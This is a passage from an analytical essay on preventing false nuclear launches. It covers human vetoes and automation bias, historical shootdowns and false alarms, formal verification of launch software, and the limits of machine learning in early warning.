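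Orlando's history supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. He thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if Petrov had reported an attack, but nobody knows this, and their own radars would soon have shown no incoming missiles. He also acknowledges that Petrov staked the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate on an educated guess. Someone who departs from his instructions may prevent a war or start one, and the well-known examples are all of people preventing war because nobody has started a nuclear war this way.

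He also suggests that the mere possibility of automatic retaliation could deter an attacker, much as a leader who seems mad might. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that giving AI a part in launch decisions would not make nuclear powers more secure.

### An adviser and a veto

Thompson thought that computers should only advise in complicated situations where the meaning of the data depends on the context. He said that all existing systems of any complexity already worked this way, with people monitoring and filtering their decisions. He also thought that nobody should deploy a system that people cannot supervise effectively. A launch system that left the president only half a minute would fail this test.

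Adding people to a system makes it harder to prove anything about it, because nobody can write a formal specification of how people will behave. Smith described this as a dilemma for designers, who can either exclude people and be more confident about what the system will do, or include them and give them a chance to correct its mistakes. He mentioned the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the design relied heavily on operators who did not act appropriately.

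A veto makes the dilemma less severe. Suppose the toy rule fires only if *s* ≥ N, *r* ≥ N and an officer consents. This system can't fire in any situation where the original rule wouldn't, so the proof that it never fires without enough tracks from both sensors still holds. The officer can only reduce the number of launches. The number of false launches a veto would prevent depends on how often officers refuse when the machine is wrong.

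### Obeying a prompt against accurate gauges

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment that separates two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the computer, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the computer did not flag it.

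Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, report when they passed points on a map and respond when gauges entered a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told them the aid could make mistakes but the other instruments were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

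| Result, on average | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions obeyed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Almost a quarter of the students with the aid obeyed all six wrong instructions, even though they underrated its accuracy. On average they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time.

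The aid still improved the students' overall performance because it was usually right. In most jobs that would be a good reason to keep it, but an officer's veto is meant to catch the rare cases when the machine is wrong, and the students with the aid did badly in those cases.

If officers approved 65% of false alarms, one false alarm per decade would lead to a false launch about every 15 years, compared with every ten years with no veto. This shows how little a human veto helps if the person mostly agrees with the machine. The figure is only an illustration, because officers deciding on a nuclear launch would surely take more care than students earning course credit.

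Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could show a fire. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone would not be enough evidence of a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

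Adding a second person may not help catch errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Having two officers in a missile launch centre protects against one of them acting alone, but both see only the order.

### Three shootings-down

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. In 1993 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, concluded after a second investigation that the aircraft had held a constant compass heading for more than five hours. The crew had probably left the autopilot in the wrong mode, or switched to the right one too late for it to take effect, and did not notice.

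The Soviet radars tracked a real aircraft where it should not have been, but people misidentified it. Soviet commanders assumed it was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane, a type that had been flying in the area that night, and did not make every effort to check, partly because it was about to leave their airspace. The fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, said years later that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a civilian type of aircraft. He did not tell the ground controllers, and they did not ask.

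On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship had Aegis, an advanced computer system for tracking aircraft and directing weapons.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The investigators thought that stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously make the data fit the events they expect, could explain why the crew saw an attack. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.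 A simple program that blocked firing at climbing aircraft would have prevented the Airbus from being shot down.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the machine was wrong and people trusted it. Horowitz and colleagues note that human operators kept the final authority to fire in both shootings, and cite Army research which found Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence.

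(Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that Patriots downed "several" friendly aircraft in 2003, but Horowitz and colleagues count two.)

The Patriot crews believed faulty equipment, while the *Vincennes* crew misreported correct data to their captain. The usual advice against automation bias, to be more sceptical of the computer, would have helped the Patriot crews but not the crew of the *Vincennes*. In both cases, as in the Korean one, the people involved thought they faced a threat and did not look hard enough for evidence that they were wrong.

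### A person with a few seconds

The false alarms largely support Smith's view that a person with only seconds to decide is as worrying as a machine. In 1979 officers took several minutes to reach a firm conclusion. Thompson says, without giving a source, that the officer who checked the Thule report took 15 to 20 minutes to do so. If so, the check took longer than the entire time an American president would have today.

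The exception is knowledge that a person already has. Petrov did not have to look up how many missiles a first strike would involve. An experienced officer might therefore recognise an implausible alarm within seconds. But time pressure also makes people rely more on first impressions. According to a summary in the Texas National Security Review (2025), Rose McDermott uses Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytic thinking to explain how common biases can undermine deterrence when time is short. Intuition led Petrov to judge that the alarm was false, but it also led the *Vincennes* crew to believe, wrongly, that they were under attack.

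A person with only a few seconds to decide is slightly safer than a machine if the alarm looks wrong to an expert, but no safer if it looks right. The simulated attack at NORAD was hard to judge because the officers had to check it against the sensors, which took more than a few seconds.

More time does not guarantee a better decision. Soviet air defence followed Flight 007, with interruptions, for about two hours. Much of that time was of little use because commanders had already settled on an explanation.

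### Dismissing a real attack

On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii detected a very large group of aircraft more than 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the information centre, where an inexperienced lieutenant, Kermit Tyler, told them not to worry about it. He knew American B-17 bombers were due from California. The aircraft were Japanese, and they attacked Pearl Harbor roughly half an hour later.

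Tyler reasoned much as the officers did in 1960. The radar was new, an attack seemed unlikely, and he had an innocent explanation from outside knowledge. If he had been right, his decision would have been another example of good judgement preventing a false alarm.

People can also trust an algorithm too little. Horowitz and colleagues describe research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make a mistake. They often still prefer the human forecaster even when the algorithm performs better. Officers who have seen several false alarms may therefore be too ready to dismiss the next one. The warning system may also miss an attack, and the people who depend on it may then miss it too, like the students whose computer gave no alert.

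How cautious officers should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *F* the harm done by launching on a false alarm and *M* the harm done by failing to launch during a real attack. Launching does less expected harm than waiting only if

```
p × M  >  (1 − p) × F,     that is, if     p  >  F / (F + M)
```

If a false launch is 99 times as bad as a missed one, the government should launch only if it is more than 99% sure that the attack is real. If a false launch is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. Petrov's 50/50 estimate would justify a launch only if a false launch were no worse than a missed one.

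For the United States, *M* is limited, because a president who wrongly dismisses a warning can still retaliate with submarines. The attack would kill enormous numbers of people, but launching the silo missiles would not stop warheads already in flight. *M* is larger for a country that keeps nearly all its weapons in silos, so its officers would have a stronger reason to believe an alarm. In both cases, launching on a false alarm would probably start the nuclear war the weapons were supposed to prevent, so officers should normally prefer the risk of dismissing a real attack.

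### More than a signature

Government pledges to keep nuclear weapons under human control mostly don't specify what the human must be able to do. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The experiments and accidents suggest what those safeguards would need to do.

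Whoever approves a launch needs information that has not passed through the system he is checking, such as the direct sensor data that SAC's officers had in 1979 and 1980. Independent information isn't enough, since Skitka's students had accurate gauges and often followed the computer anyway. One remedy would be for an officer to read the sensor data and record a judgement before he sees the computer's conclusion. Giving him more data could make things worse. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

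The person assessing a warning also needs enough time to use the information available. A checking procedure that takes six minutes is useless if the decision has to be made in two. A government that can't provide the time has to change its launch policy, because better displays or training won't let people check evidence that hasn't arrived yet.

Training helps with some errors. In the study of two-person crews, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but they still missed events that the computer did not announce. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Patriot operators now train on scenarios like those of 2003.

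The fourth requirement is authority to refuse, which officers must be able to use without being punished. Chatham House says that Petrov received an official reprimand for not following protocol. Blair describes American warning crews who lost their jobs because they took eight minutes to cancel an alarm. An officer who expects to be punished for hesitating will approve alarms more quickly.

This authority is most useful to people who can see the evidence. A missile crew cannot see it, so its refusal would be as likely to block a justified order as a mistaken one. The duty officers at the warning centres are better able to judge, and so are the president's advisers if they hear about the raw data as well as the conclusion.

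A sense of responsibility also seems to matter, but it may be hard to create just by telling people they are responsible. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, so careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. Many pilots also "remembered" warning signs that had not been there, which is a reason not to rely on officers' own accounts of how carefully they checked.

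A better way to test whether human control works is to insert false alarms into exercises, without telling officers which ones are false, and count how many they reject. To show with 99% confidence that officers approve fewer than 1% of false alarms, a government would need about 460 in a row without an approval. This is feasible, unlike the million-year tests of launch software, although officers in an exercise may suspect that the alarm isn't real. The exercises would also have to include simulated attacks that officers should accept, because otherwise someone who rejected every alarm would pass. The government would have to keep the exercise data separate from the live warning system, because a simulated attack caused the 1979 alarm.

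## Which launch failures can verified software prevent today?

Verified software can stop a launch system from accepting an order without valid codes, keep test data off live displays, and reject messages corrupted by a fault. It can also ensure that every missile shown on a warning display matches a sensor report, but not that the report is true. American rules for nuclear weapon software require several of these properties, but not a mathematical proof of them.

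### From a few hundred lines to an operating system

In 1985, researchers could verify programs of a few hundred lines. In 2009, a group in Sydney finished a proof for seL4, a microkernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the processor and memory and decides what other programs may do. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that did the work, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages. People wrote the proof and a computer checked it. The whole project took about 25 person-years. The group knew of only one larger proof, from the Verisoft project, which reported about 245,000 proof steps.

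The proof shows that the kernel's C code always behaves as its abstract specification requires. According to *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010), the proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the system work correctly. Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes a proof that the kernel's machine code matches the C code, and proofs that the kernel enforces limits on which programs may access what and on how information flows between them. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* adds that the proofs now cover several types of processor and the initialisation of the system.

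Another way to deal with the compiler is to verify it. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France did this with CompCert, a C compiler, by proving that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program allows. When researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs in 2011, they found errors in all of them, but the errors in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. This is good evidence that such proofs remove real bugs.

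The research agency DARPA tried the approach on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. In one test, hired hackers started with control of some of the less important software on board but could not use it to reach the flight controls.

The helicopter test also shows how engineers can limit the work of proving software correct. The seL4 project verified about 300 lines of code per person-year and needed some 27 lines of proof for each line of code. NORAD's computers ran over 10 million instructions in 1981. If each had been a line of C, verifying them at that rate would have taken more than 30,000 person-years. A second project would take less work, because the 25 person-years at Sydney included research and new tools. Engineers can instead verify a small kernel that isolates the other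 programs from one another, and then verify only the programs that matter most. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein hopes to use this approach to gain assurance about systems with around a million lines of code.

Language models can now write proofs, which may greatly reduce the work of verifying software. Using models for this is fairly safe because a proof checker rejects any invalid step, whether a person or a model wrote it. But if a model also writes the specification, someone who understands the system still has to read it.

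### Properties that a proof can cover

Several failures in nuclear command and control correspond to properties that engineers can state exactly in terms of programs and messages.

| Failure | What a proof can show | What people must still ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on a forged order | The program rejects every order without a matching code | Nobody has stolen the codes |
| A crew member acting alone | The program sends no launch signal without two separate human actions | Two different people perform them |
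| Test data on a live display | No permitted path leads from the simulator to the display | Nobody creates another path |
| A corrupted message | The receiver rejects any message with up to a given number of wrong bits | Faults do not change more bits than that |
| An intruder in less important software | That software cannot alter the launch program | The processor enforces the limits |
| Missiles that appear during processing | Every missile on the display matches a sensor report | The sensors are right |

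The last row covers part of the problem of false warnings. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, a chapter on how the United States would launch its land-based missiles, follows the information from the sensors to the president. Deceiving both the satellites and the radars in a coordinated way is hard, so a phantom attack is more likely to arise in the systems that combine and relay their reports. Both NORAD failures, in 1979 and 1980, fit this description, since the displays showed missiles that no sensor had detected.

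If these systems were proved correct, the only remaining false warnings would be those that start at the sensors, such as the moon echo and the sunlit clouds. The president could still ignore the sensors, since the chapter points out that no procedure obliges him to consider their reports. It also notes that a valid launch order is supposed to lead inevitably to a launch, so software that meets this requirement will carry out a mistaken order too.

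### Keeping a simulated attack off the live display

The third row of the table makes a good example because its proof is short. Suppose that a warning centre runs a simulator for training on the same computer as its live software. A verified kernel controls which programs may exchange data, and an arrow from X to Y means that data may pass from X to Y:

```
simulator  → training screen
simulator  → test log
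satellites → analysis
radars     → analysis
analysis   → live display
```

*Specification:* no data from the simulator ever reaches the live display.

We assume that only the simulator holds simulated data at the start, that data moves only along the arrows, and that nobody changes the arrows while the system is running.

*Theorem:* under these assumptions, the system meets the specification.

Let R be the simulator and everything you can reach from it by following arrows. Here, those are the training screen and the test log. The proof must show that simulated data never leaves R.

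The claim is true at the start, when only the simulator holds such data. Suppose it is true after some number of transfers, and the next transfer goes from X to Y. If X holds simulated data, then X is in R, and Y is in R too because there is an arrow from X to Y. If X holds no simulated data, the transfer can't carry any. Either way the claim remains true, so it holds after any number of transfers. The live display is not in R, so it never receives simulated data.

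Suppose an engineer lets the analysis program read the test log, to compare old exercises with new data. This adds an arrow from the test log to the analysis program. R then includes the analysis program and the live display, and the proof fails. Even in a system with thousands of programs, a computer can immediately find the path that breaks the proof and warn the engineers before anyone runs an exercise.

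The theorem is easy to prove, so most of the work is in justifying its assumptions. The seL4 proofs support the assumption that programs on one computer can exchange data only where the kernel allows it. They don't cover a cable to a second computer, or an officer who reports simulated numbers from the training screen by telephone.

### The case for proof in nuclear command systems

*Formal Methods for NC3 Systems* (Wick, 2020) is the most direct proposal to use such proofs in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Adam Wick wrote the paper for the Nautilus Institute, a security think tank. He is a scientist at Galois, which makes verification tools, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

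He argues mainly that nuclear command systems are unusually hard to test. They run less often than commercial systems, and their most important use would come at an unpredictable time, when parts of the network might already have failed. A message that normally travels by satellite might have to go by modem over old telephone lines. People can't think through all the combinations of main and backup links, but a program can examine them systematically.

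Wick divides the work into two proofs. The first shows that a protocol (the rules by which computers exchange messages) has the properties its designers want, such as always eventually being ready to receive data. Automatic tools for this have existed for decades. The second shows that the code follows the protocol, and practical tools for it are more recent. Galois used its own tool to verify key components of Amazon's cloud storage service, and the tool repeats the proofs whenever the code changes.

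Wick also recommends testing the assumptions of each proof. When Galois proves that a program matches a cipher's specification, it still runs the program on examples with known answers, because the specification might be wrong. This answers part of Smith's objection in practice, but it works better for ciphers than for missile attacks because other people have already worked out the right answers for ciphers.

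Wick would like verified hardware to start verified boot software, which would start a verified kernel, and so on up to the applications. He concedes that this is beyond most projects and that specifying and verifying a whole complex system is "still a ways off". For now, he asks designers of future systems to write down their goals and supply an executable specification, a description of the protocol precise enough for a computer to run. Even without a proof, this would reduce misunderstandings, particularly in systems that several countries share and must describe in more than one language.

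### How the Air Force certifies launch software

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) gives the American rules for the software of bombers and land-based missiles. The rules centre on "critical signals", which include those that authorise, arm or launch a weapon, and the safing command that returns it to a safe state.

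The manual requires every critical signal to start with a deliberate act by an authorised person, though it treats this intent as implicit in a safing command. The software may send the final launch signal only after two separate human confirmations that nobody could give by accident. It may automate that last step if people consented earlier in the sequence. One action by one person must be enough to cancel. The manual also warns against a design that would prepare a weapon automatically unless an operator intervened. As written, these rules would exclude the fully automatic launch system that Smith discussed.

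They also require the kind of protection that NORAD's messages lacked in 1980. Any two valid signals must differ in at least three bits, so that an error in two bits can't turn one into the other. Signals of 00111 for "safe" and 11001 for "launch" would meet this rule because they differ in four bits. The manual also rules out pairs such as 00111 and 11000, presumably because a fault that reversed every bit would turn a safe signal into a launch signal.

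Software that creates, changes or checks a critical signal must undergo a "nuclear safety cross-check analysis" by an organisation independent of the developer in management, finances and technical work. This organisation draws up its own requirements and looks for sabotage as well as mistakes. It keeps its methods secret from the developer, and its former staff can't join the developer's team for at least three years. At the end, it compiles the code itself and compares the result with the delivered program bit by bit.

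The cross-check can use testing, demonstration, inspection and analysis. A proof could count as analysis, but the manual does not require one. According to the manual, running the software is more likely to reveal abnormal behaviour than analysis and inspection, especially in complex systems. That is reasonable advice for finding unexpected behaviour, but a proof would give more assurance that a launch program never fires without two confirmations.

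One design in the manual seems ideal for such a proof. A small device sits between the main processor and the weapon and listens for a regular "keep alive" message. If the message stops, the device switches off every critical function. The main processor can then run complicated software, because the device makes the weapon safe if that software stops working. The device is so simple that engineers could plausibly prove it perfect, as Littlewood and Rushby assumed of their second channel. (It would not help if the main software went wrong but kept sending the message.)

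A companion manual, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023), sets numerical limits on what faults and failures may cause:

| Event | Probability must be below |
|---|---|
| Unintended programmed launch of a ground-launched missile | 1 in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime |
| Accidental ignition of a missile's rocket motor | 1 in 10 million per missile over the system's lifetime |
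| Nuclear explosion without the weapon's unique signals or conditions | 1 in a billion per weapon over the stockpile's lifetime |
| Nuclear explosion in an abnormal environment, without those signals | 1 in a million per weapon during the exposure |

The first two limits apply in normal environments. By the 4.6/*r* rule, confirming the first by testing would require observing 4.6 trillion missile lifetimes, so designers have to calculate the probability by combining the failure rates of separate barriers. As with the two sensors, the result depends on whether the barriers fail independently.

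For a force of 400 missiles, the first limit allows a one in 2.5 billion chance of an unintended launch over the system's lifetime. Like Garwin's calculation about launch codes, this figure leaves out launches on a false alarm, because the limit covers only "faults and failures in the nuclear weapons system". The standards behind both manuals allow any launch that a "competent authority" has ordered.

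The software rules may have changed since the 2022 amendment. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) reports that engineers were rewriting the software manual in June 2025 and expected to publish it later that year.

### Leveson's case for less software

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped run the experiment with 27 versions of a launch program. She doubts better software is the right goal. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she argues that nuclear weapons have been safe because engineers were conservative and kept software out of critical functions.

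Her example is the protection against accidental explosions, which uses simple mechanical devices and three principles. *Isolation* means a barrier separates the detonators from any source of energy. *Incompatibility* means the barrier opens only to a signal unlike anything an accident would produce. *Inoperability* means that in a fire or crash, some essential part fails before the barrier does, so the weapon can no longer explode. Several bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed during the Cold War, including one near Thule in Greenland and one at Palomares in Spain, and none of the crashes caused a nuclear explosion.

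Leveson's second argument is that modern accidents often happen even though every component meets its requirements. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded. The software's designers had been told that such a signal meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software switched off the engines too early. In another case, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front of him in a planned test. An antenna was in the way, so the software selected a missile in a better position, which was live.

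In a magazine column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she says more bluntly that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." She also says there that verification can only show that two formal models are consistent, which is Smith's point about relative consistency. "Virtually all" is a strong claim, but the five best-known false alarms give it some support.

An analysis of the American missile-defence system in 2005 gave examples closer to a nuclear launch. Leveson describes them using a fictional system because the details of the real one are secret. In the first, an operator switches off every rule for deciding when a radar track is out of date. Old tracks then count as active indefinitely, and the system can prepare to fire when there is no target. In the second, the launch station switches from simulated missiles to live ones. For a short time the fire-control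 computer has no record of the change, and a command it sends as a test can reach the live launcher.

In the third example, the computer sends "fire enable", identifies the target as friendly and sends "fire disable". The two messages travel on different channels, and the first is delayed. The launcher receives "disable" and then "enable", so it remains ready to fire.

Wick's tools could find the third problem. A model checker, which is a program that tries every possible sequence of events in a protocol, would find the reversed order immediately if the model allowed for delays. The designers could then number the messages and have the launcher ignore any message with a lower number than one it has already received:

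```
enable (1) arrives, then disable (2):   launcher ends disabled
disable (2) arrives, then enable (1):   launcher ignores 1, stays disabled
```

The messages can arrive only in these two orders, so the launcher ends up disabled whenever both arrive. It may still fire if "disable" is lost or comes too late.

But the model checker checks only the properties it has been given. Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, helps analysts find those properties. They list each command in the system, ask when it would be dangerous, and then look for how those circumstances could arise. Analysts can use the method to identify a late "enable" as a possible danger, and a proof can then show whether the new design handles it in every case.

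Leveson and Wick therefore disagree more about how much software to trust than about method. Both want engineers to settle the requirements before writing code and to put their assumptions in writing. Leveson also accepts that software can be very reliable. She praises the space shuttle's flight software, which had few errors because NASA planned it carefully, documented it and reviewed every change. She adds that it will no longer be possible to keep software out of critical functions, so she advises using as little of it as possible.

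Mechanical barriers seem preferable where they can do the job, because a safety pin doesn't depend on a compiler and an intruder can't remove it over a network. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force*, notes that maintenance crews already use pins and manual switches to keep a missile from launching while they work on it. The Air Force could leave these in place every day, but a crew would then have to visit each silo before a launch. Launch on warning leaves no time for that, so the Air Force must rely on barriers it can remove electronically, and verification is most useful for those.

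### Chips, compilers, repairs and intruders

A proof about software applies to a real missile only if the chips behave as the proof assumes. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a set of weaknesses in how nearly all modern processors carry out instructions. Attackers can use them to read data that should be out of reach. Borja reports that manufacturers could neither fix them completely with software nor replace all the chips. A proof that information can't leak between programs doesn't rule out such a weakness if its model of the processor leaves out the feature that causes it.

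Engineers can also verify the design of a simple chip, but the chip still has to be made, installed and maintained correctly. Blair described an electronic fault at a missile site, which *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical* traces to a faulty circuit board. The fault would have blocked a launch rather than caused one. Independent inspection is the main protection against bad boards and loose connections, and it also protects against deliberate damage.

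The Air Force does not certify compilers, but its software manual requires developers to buy them in a way that hides their intended use, so that a supplier can't plant malicious code meant for nuclear weapons. This makes targeted sabotage harder but doesn't protect against ordinary compiler bugs. A verified compiler, or a proof about the machine code itself, would protect against them.

Maintenance can also make a proof out of date, because a proof applies to one version of a program and a small repair may break an assumption elsewhere in the system. Rerunning the proofs automatically after each change, as Amazon does, solves this problem for the code but not for changes to the wiring.

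Attackers will usually look for something the proof doesn't cover. Borja cites a 2018 report by Congress's auditors on new American weapons, including nuclear ones. Testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. A proof can rule out unencrypted launch messages if the specification forbids them, but it can't keep a password secret. The president's launch codes are reportedly safer in this respect because they exist only in physical form.

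## Does machine learning in early warning change the answer?

A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Such a program could prevent some false alarms, mainly those whose causes appear often in recorded sensor data. It doesn't remove model error, because the assumptions about what an attack looks like move from the specification into the training data, where they are harder to find. Engineers can prove that the program gives the same answer for similar inputs, but not that the answer is right.

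### AI in warning and command systems in late 2026

The United States pledged in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop of nuclear decisions, but the pledge leaves room for AI in early warning. Chris McGuire, who had suggested such a pledge at the White House in 2021, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that it would be "profoundly wrong" to read such limits as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command and control. He expects AI to greatly benefit early warning. His former colleague Pranay Vaddi added that how each country was bringing AI into its armed forces was "a well-kept secret".

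The known American projects mostly sort data. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and look for connections that analysts might miss.

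Observers disagree about how far this has gone. In June 2026 the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as on the cybersecurity of the command network, but the department cared more about using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already being integrated into nuclear systems.

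Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a nuclear system. Scharre and Depp treat intelligence analysis as a separate activity and say the Pentagon is quickly adopting AI for it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, because they can affect how leaders interpret a warning. The broader definition seems more useful for assessing the risk of a false launch, because a president who hears that an enemy is preparing for war will be more inclined to believe the next alarm, whichever office the report came from.

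### Fewer false alarms and more time

Agahi describes several ways AI could make warnings more reliable. It could combine data from many sensors faster than analysts can, compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and detect unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor.

A learned system can also pick up regularities that nobody thought to specify. The moon rises over Greenland many times a year, so a few months of recordings from the radar at Thule would have contained its echo repeatedly. A system trained on them could have learned to ignore those echoes if somebody had labelled them as harmless, though the station had been operating for only four days when the false alarm came. Such a system has an advantage over the kind of program Smith discussed, whose designers had to think of the moon themselves.

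If machine learning reduced false alarms from one per decade to one per century, the probability that an alarm is real would rise from 0.4% to 3.5%. This keeps the earlier assumptions of a one-in-a-million chance of attack per day and a 99% chance of detecting it. More than 96% of alarms would still be false, but there would be only a tenth as many chances to launch by mistake.

The other argument, made by Horowitz and colleagues, is that automation, used properly, could give leaders longer to decide in a crisis. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams take three minutes to assess the data. If software did this in a few seconds, a president facing missiles from Russia might have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. If the attack came from a submarine, American missiles would leave their silos between minutes 12 and 17 instead of 15 and 20, which could still be too late for an order from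 Washington.

The president gains those three minutes only if officers don't spend them comparing the software's conclusion with the raw data. If they skip that check, the president will be using the extra time to consider a report that nobody has verified.

Some companies promise much earlier warning by predicting launches. Attacking or sabotaging missiles before they are launched is known as "left of launch". The New Republic's critical article *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* says that Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. The company says its software helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not a nuclear escalation.

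Days of notice would be valuable if governments used them to talk or to move their leaders to safety. But a government that fired on such a prediction would be attacking first, on weaker evidence than launch on warning requires. Better tracking could also weaken the main alternative to launch on warning, because a country that can't hide its submarines and mobile missiles has more reason to fire them early. According to The New Republic, John Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, warned of an "especially destabilizing" situation in which AI continuously monitors other states' nuclear forces.

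### Thousands of harmless events and no attack

A machine-learning warning system would have plenty of examples of harmless events to train on. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) cites Hart and Goldwater's figures for 1979 and 1980, when American warning centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 Missile Display Conferences, the lowest of the three levels of alarm, each year. A physical signal from outside the system had set off every one. Officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America, and none was an attack.

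At 1,750 events a year, a program that judged 99.9% of them correctly would still give almost two false alarms a year. To give only one in 274,000 years, the rate calculated earlier for 99% confidence in an alarm, it could misjudge no more than one event in about 480 million.

There are no real examples of a nuclear missile attack for an early-warning system to learn from. Its designers can use test launches to train it to recognise a missile, but they have to simulate an attack, and the system will learn any mistaken ideas they have about how an enemy would carry one out.

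During the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD's screens showed data from a simulated attack. A program trained on simulated attacks might well have rated a real attack as more likely than the officers did, because the data would have closely resembled its training examples.

Rare causes of false alarms are also likely to be missing from the data. If some arrangement of sunlight and cloud fools the satellites once in 27 years on average, the chance that ten years of recordings contain no example of it is e^(−10/27), or about 69%. Machine learning therefore helps most with frequent causes, which operators would soon have noticed anyway, and much less with a cause that has never occurred before, such as the Norwegian rocket.

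Horowitz and colleagues describe two ways an enemy can deliberately make the problem worse. It can find inputs that cause a trained system to give a wrong answer with high confidence, or it can tamper with the examples the system learns from, which is called data poisoning. Poisoning an early-warning system's data might not require a break-in, because an enemy's own test launches are among the best training data. The enemy could give its test missiles a distinctive signature for years and then attack with missiles that lacked it.

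Better performance may also lead people to check less, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. If false alarms become ten times rarer but officers become ten times as likely to accept one, the risk of a false launch stays the same.

Machine learning removes some model errors and moves others into the data. The toy launch rule relied on the assumption that an attack is under way whenever both sensors report at least N tracks. A learned system relies on the assumption that future attacks and false alarms will resemble its training examples closely enough. This assumption is no easier to prove, and it is harder to review. An engineer could read the toy rule and ask about training tapes, but nobody can read through millions of recordings and see what is missing.

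### What one can prove about a neural network

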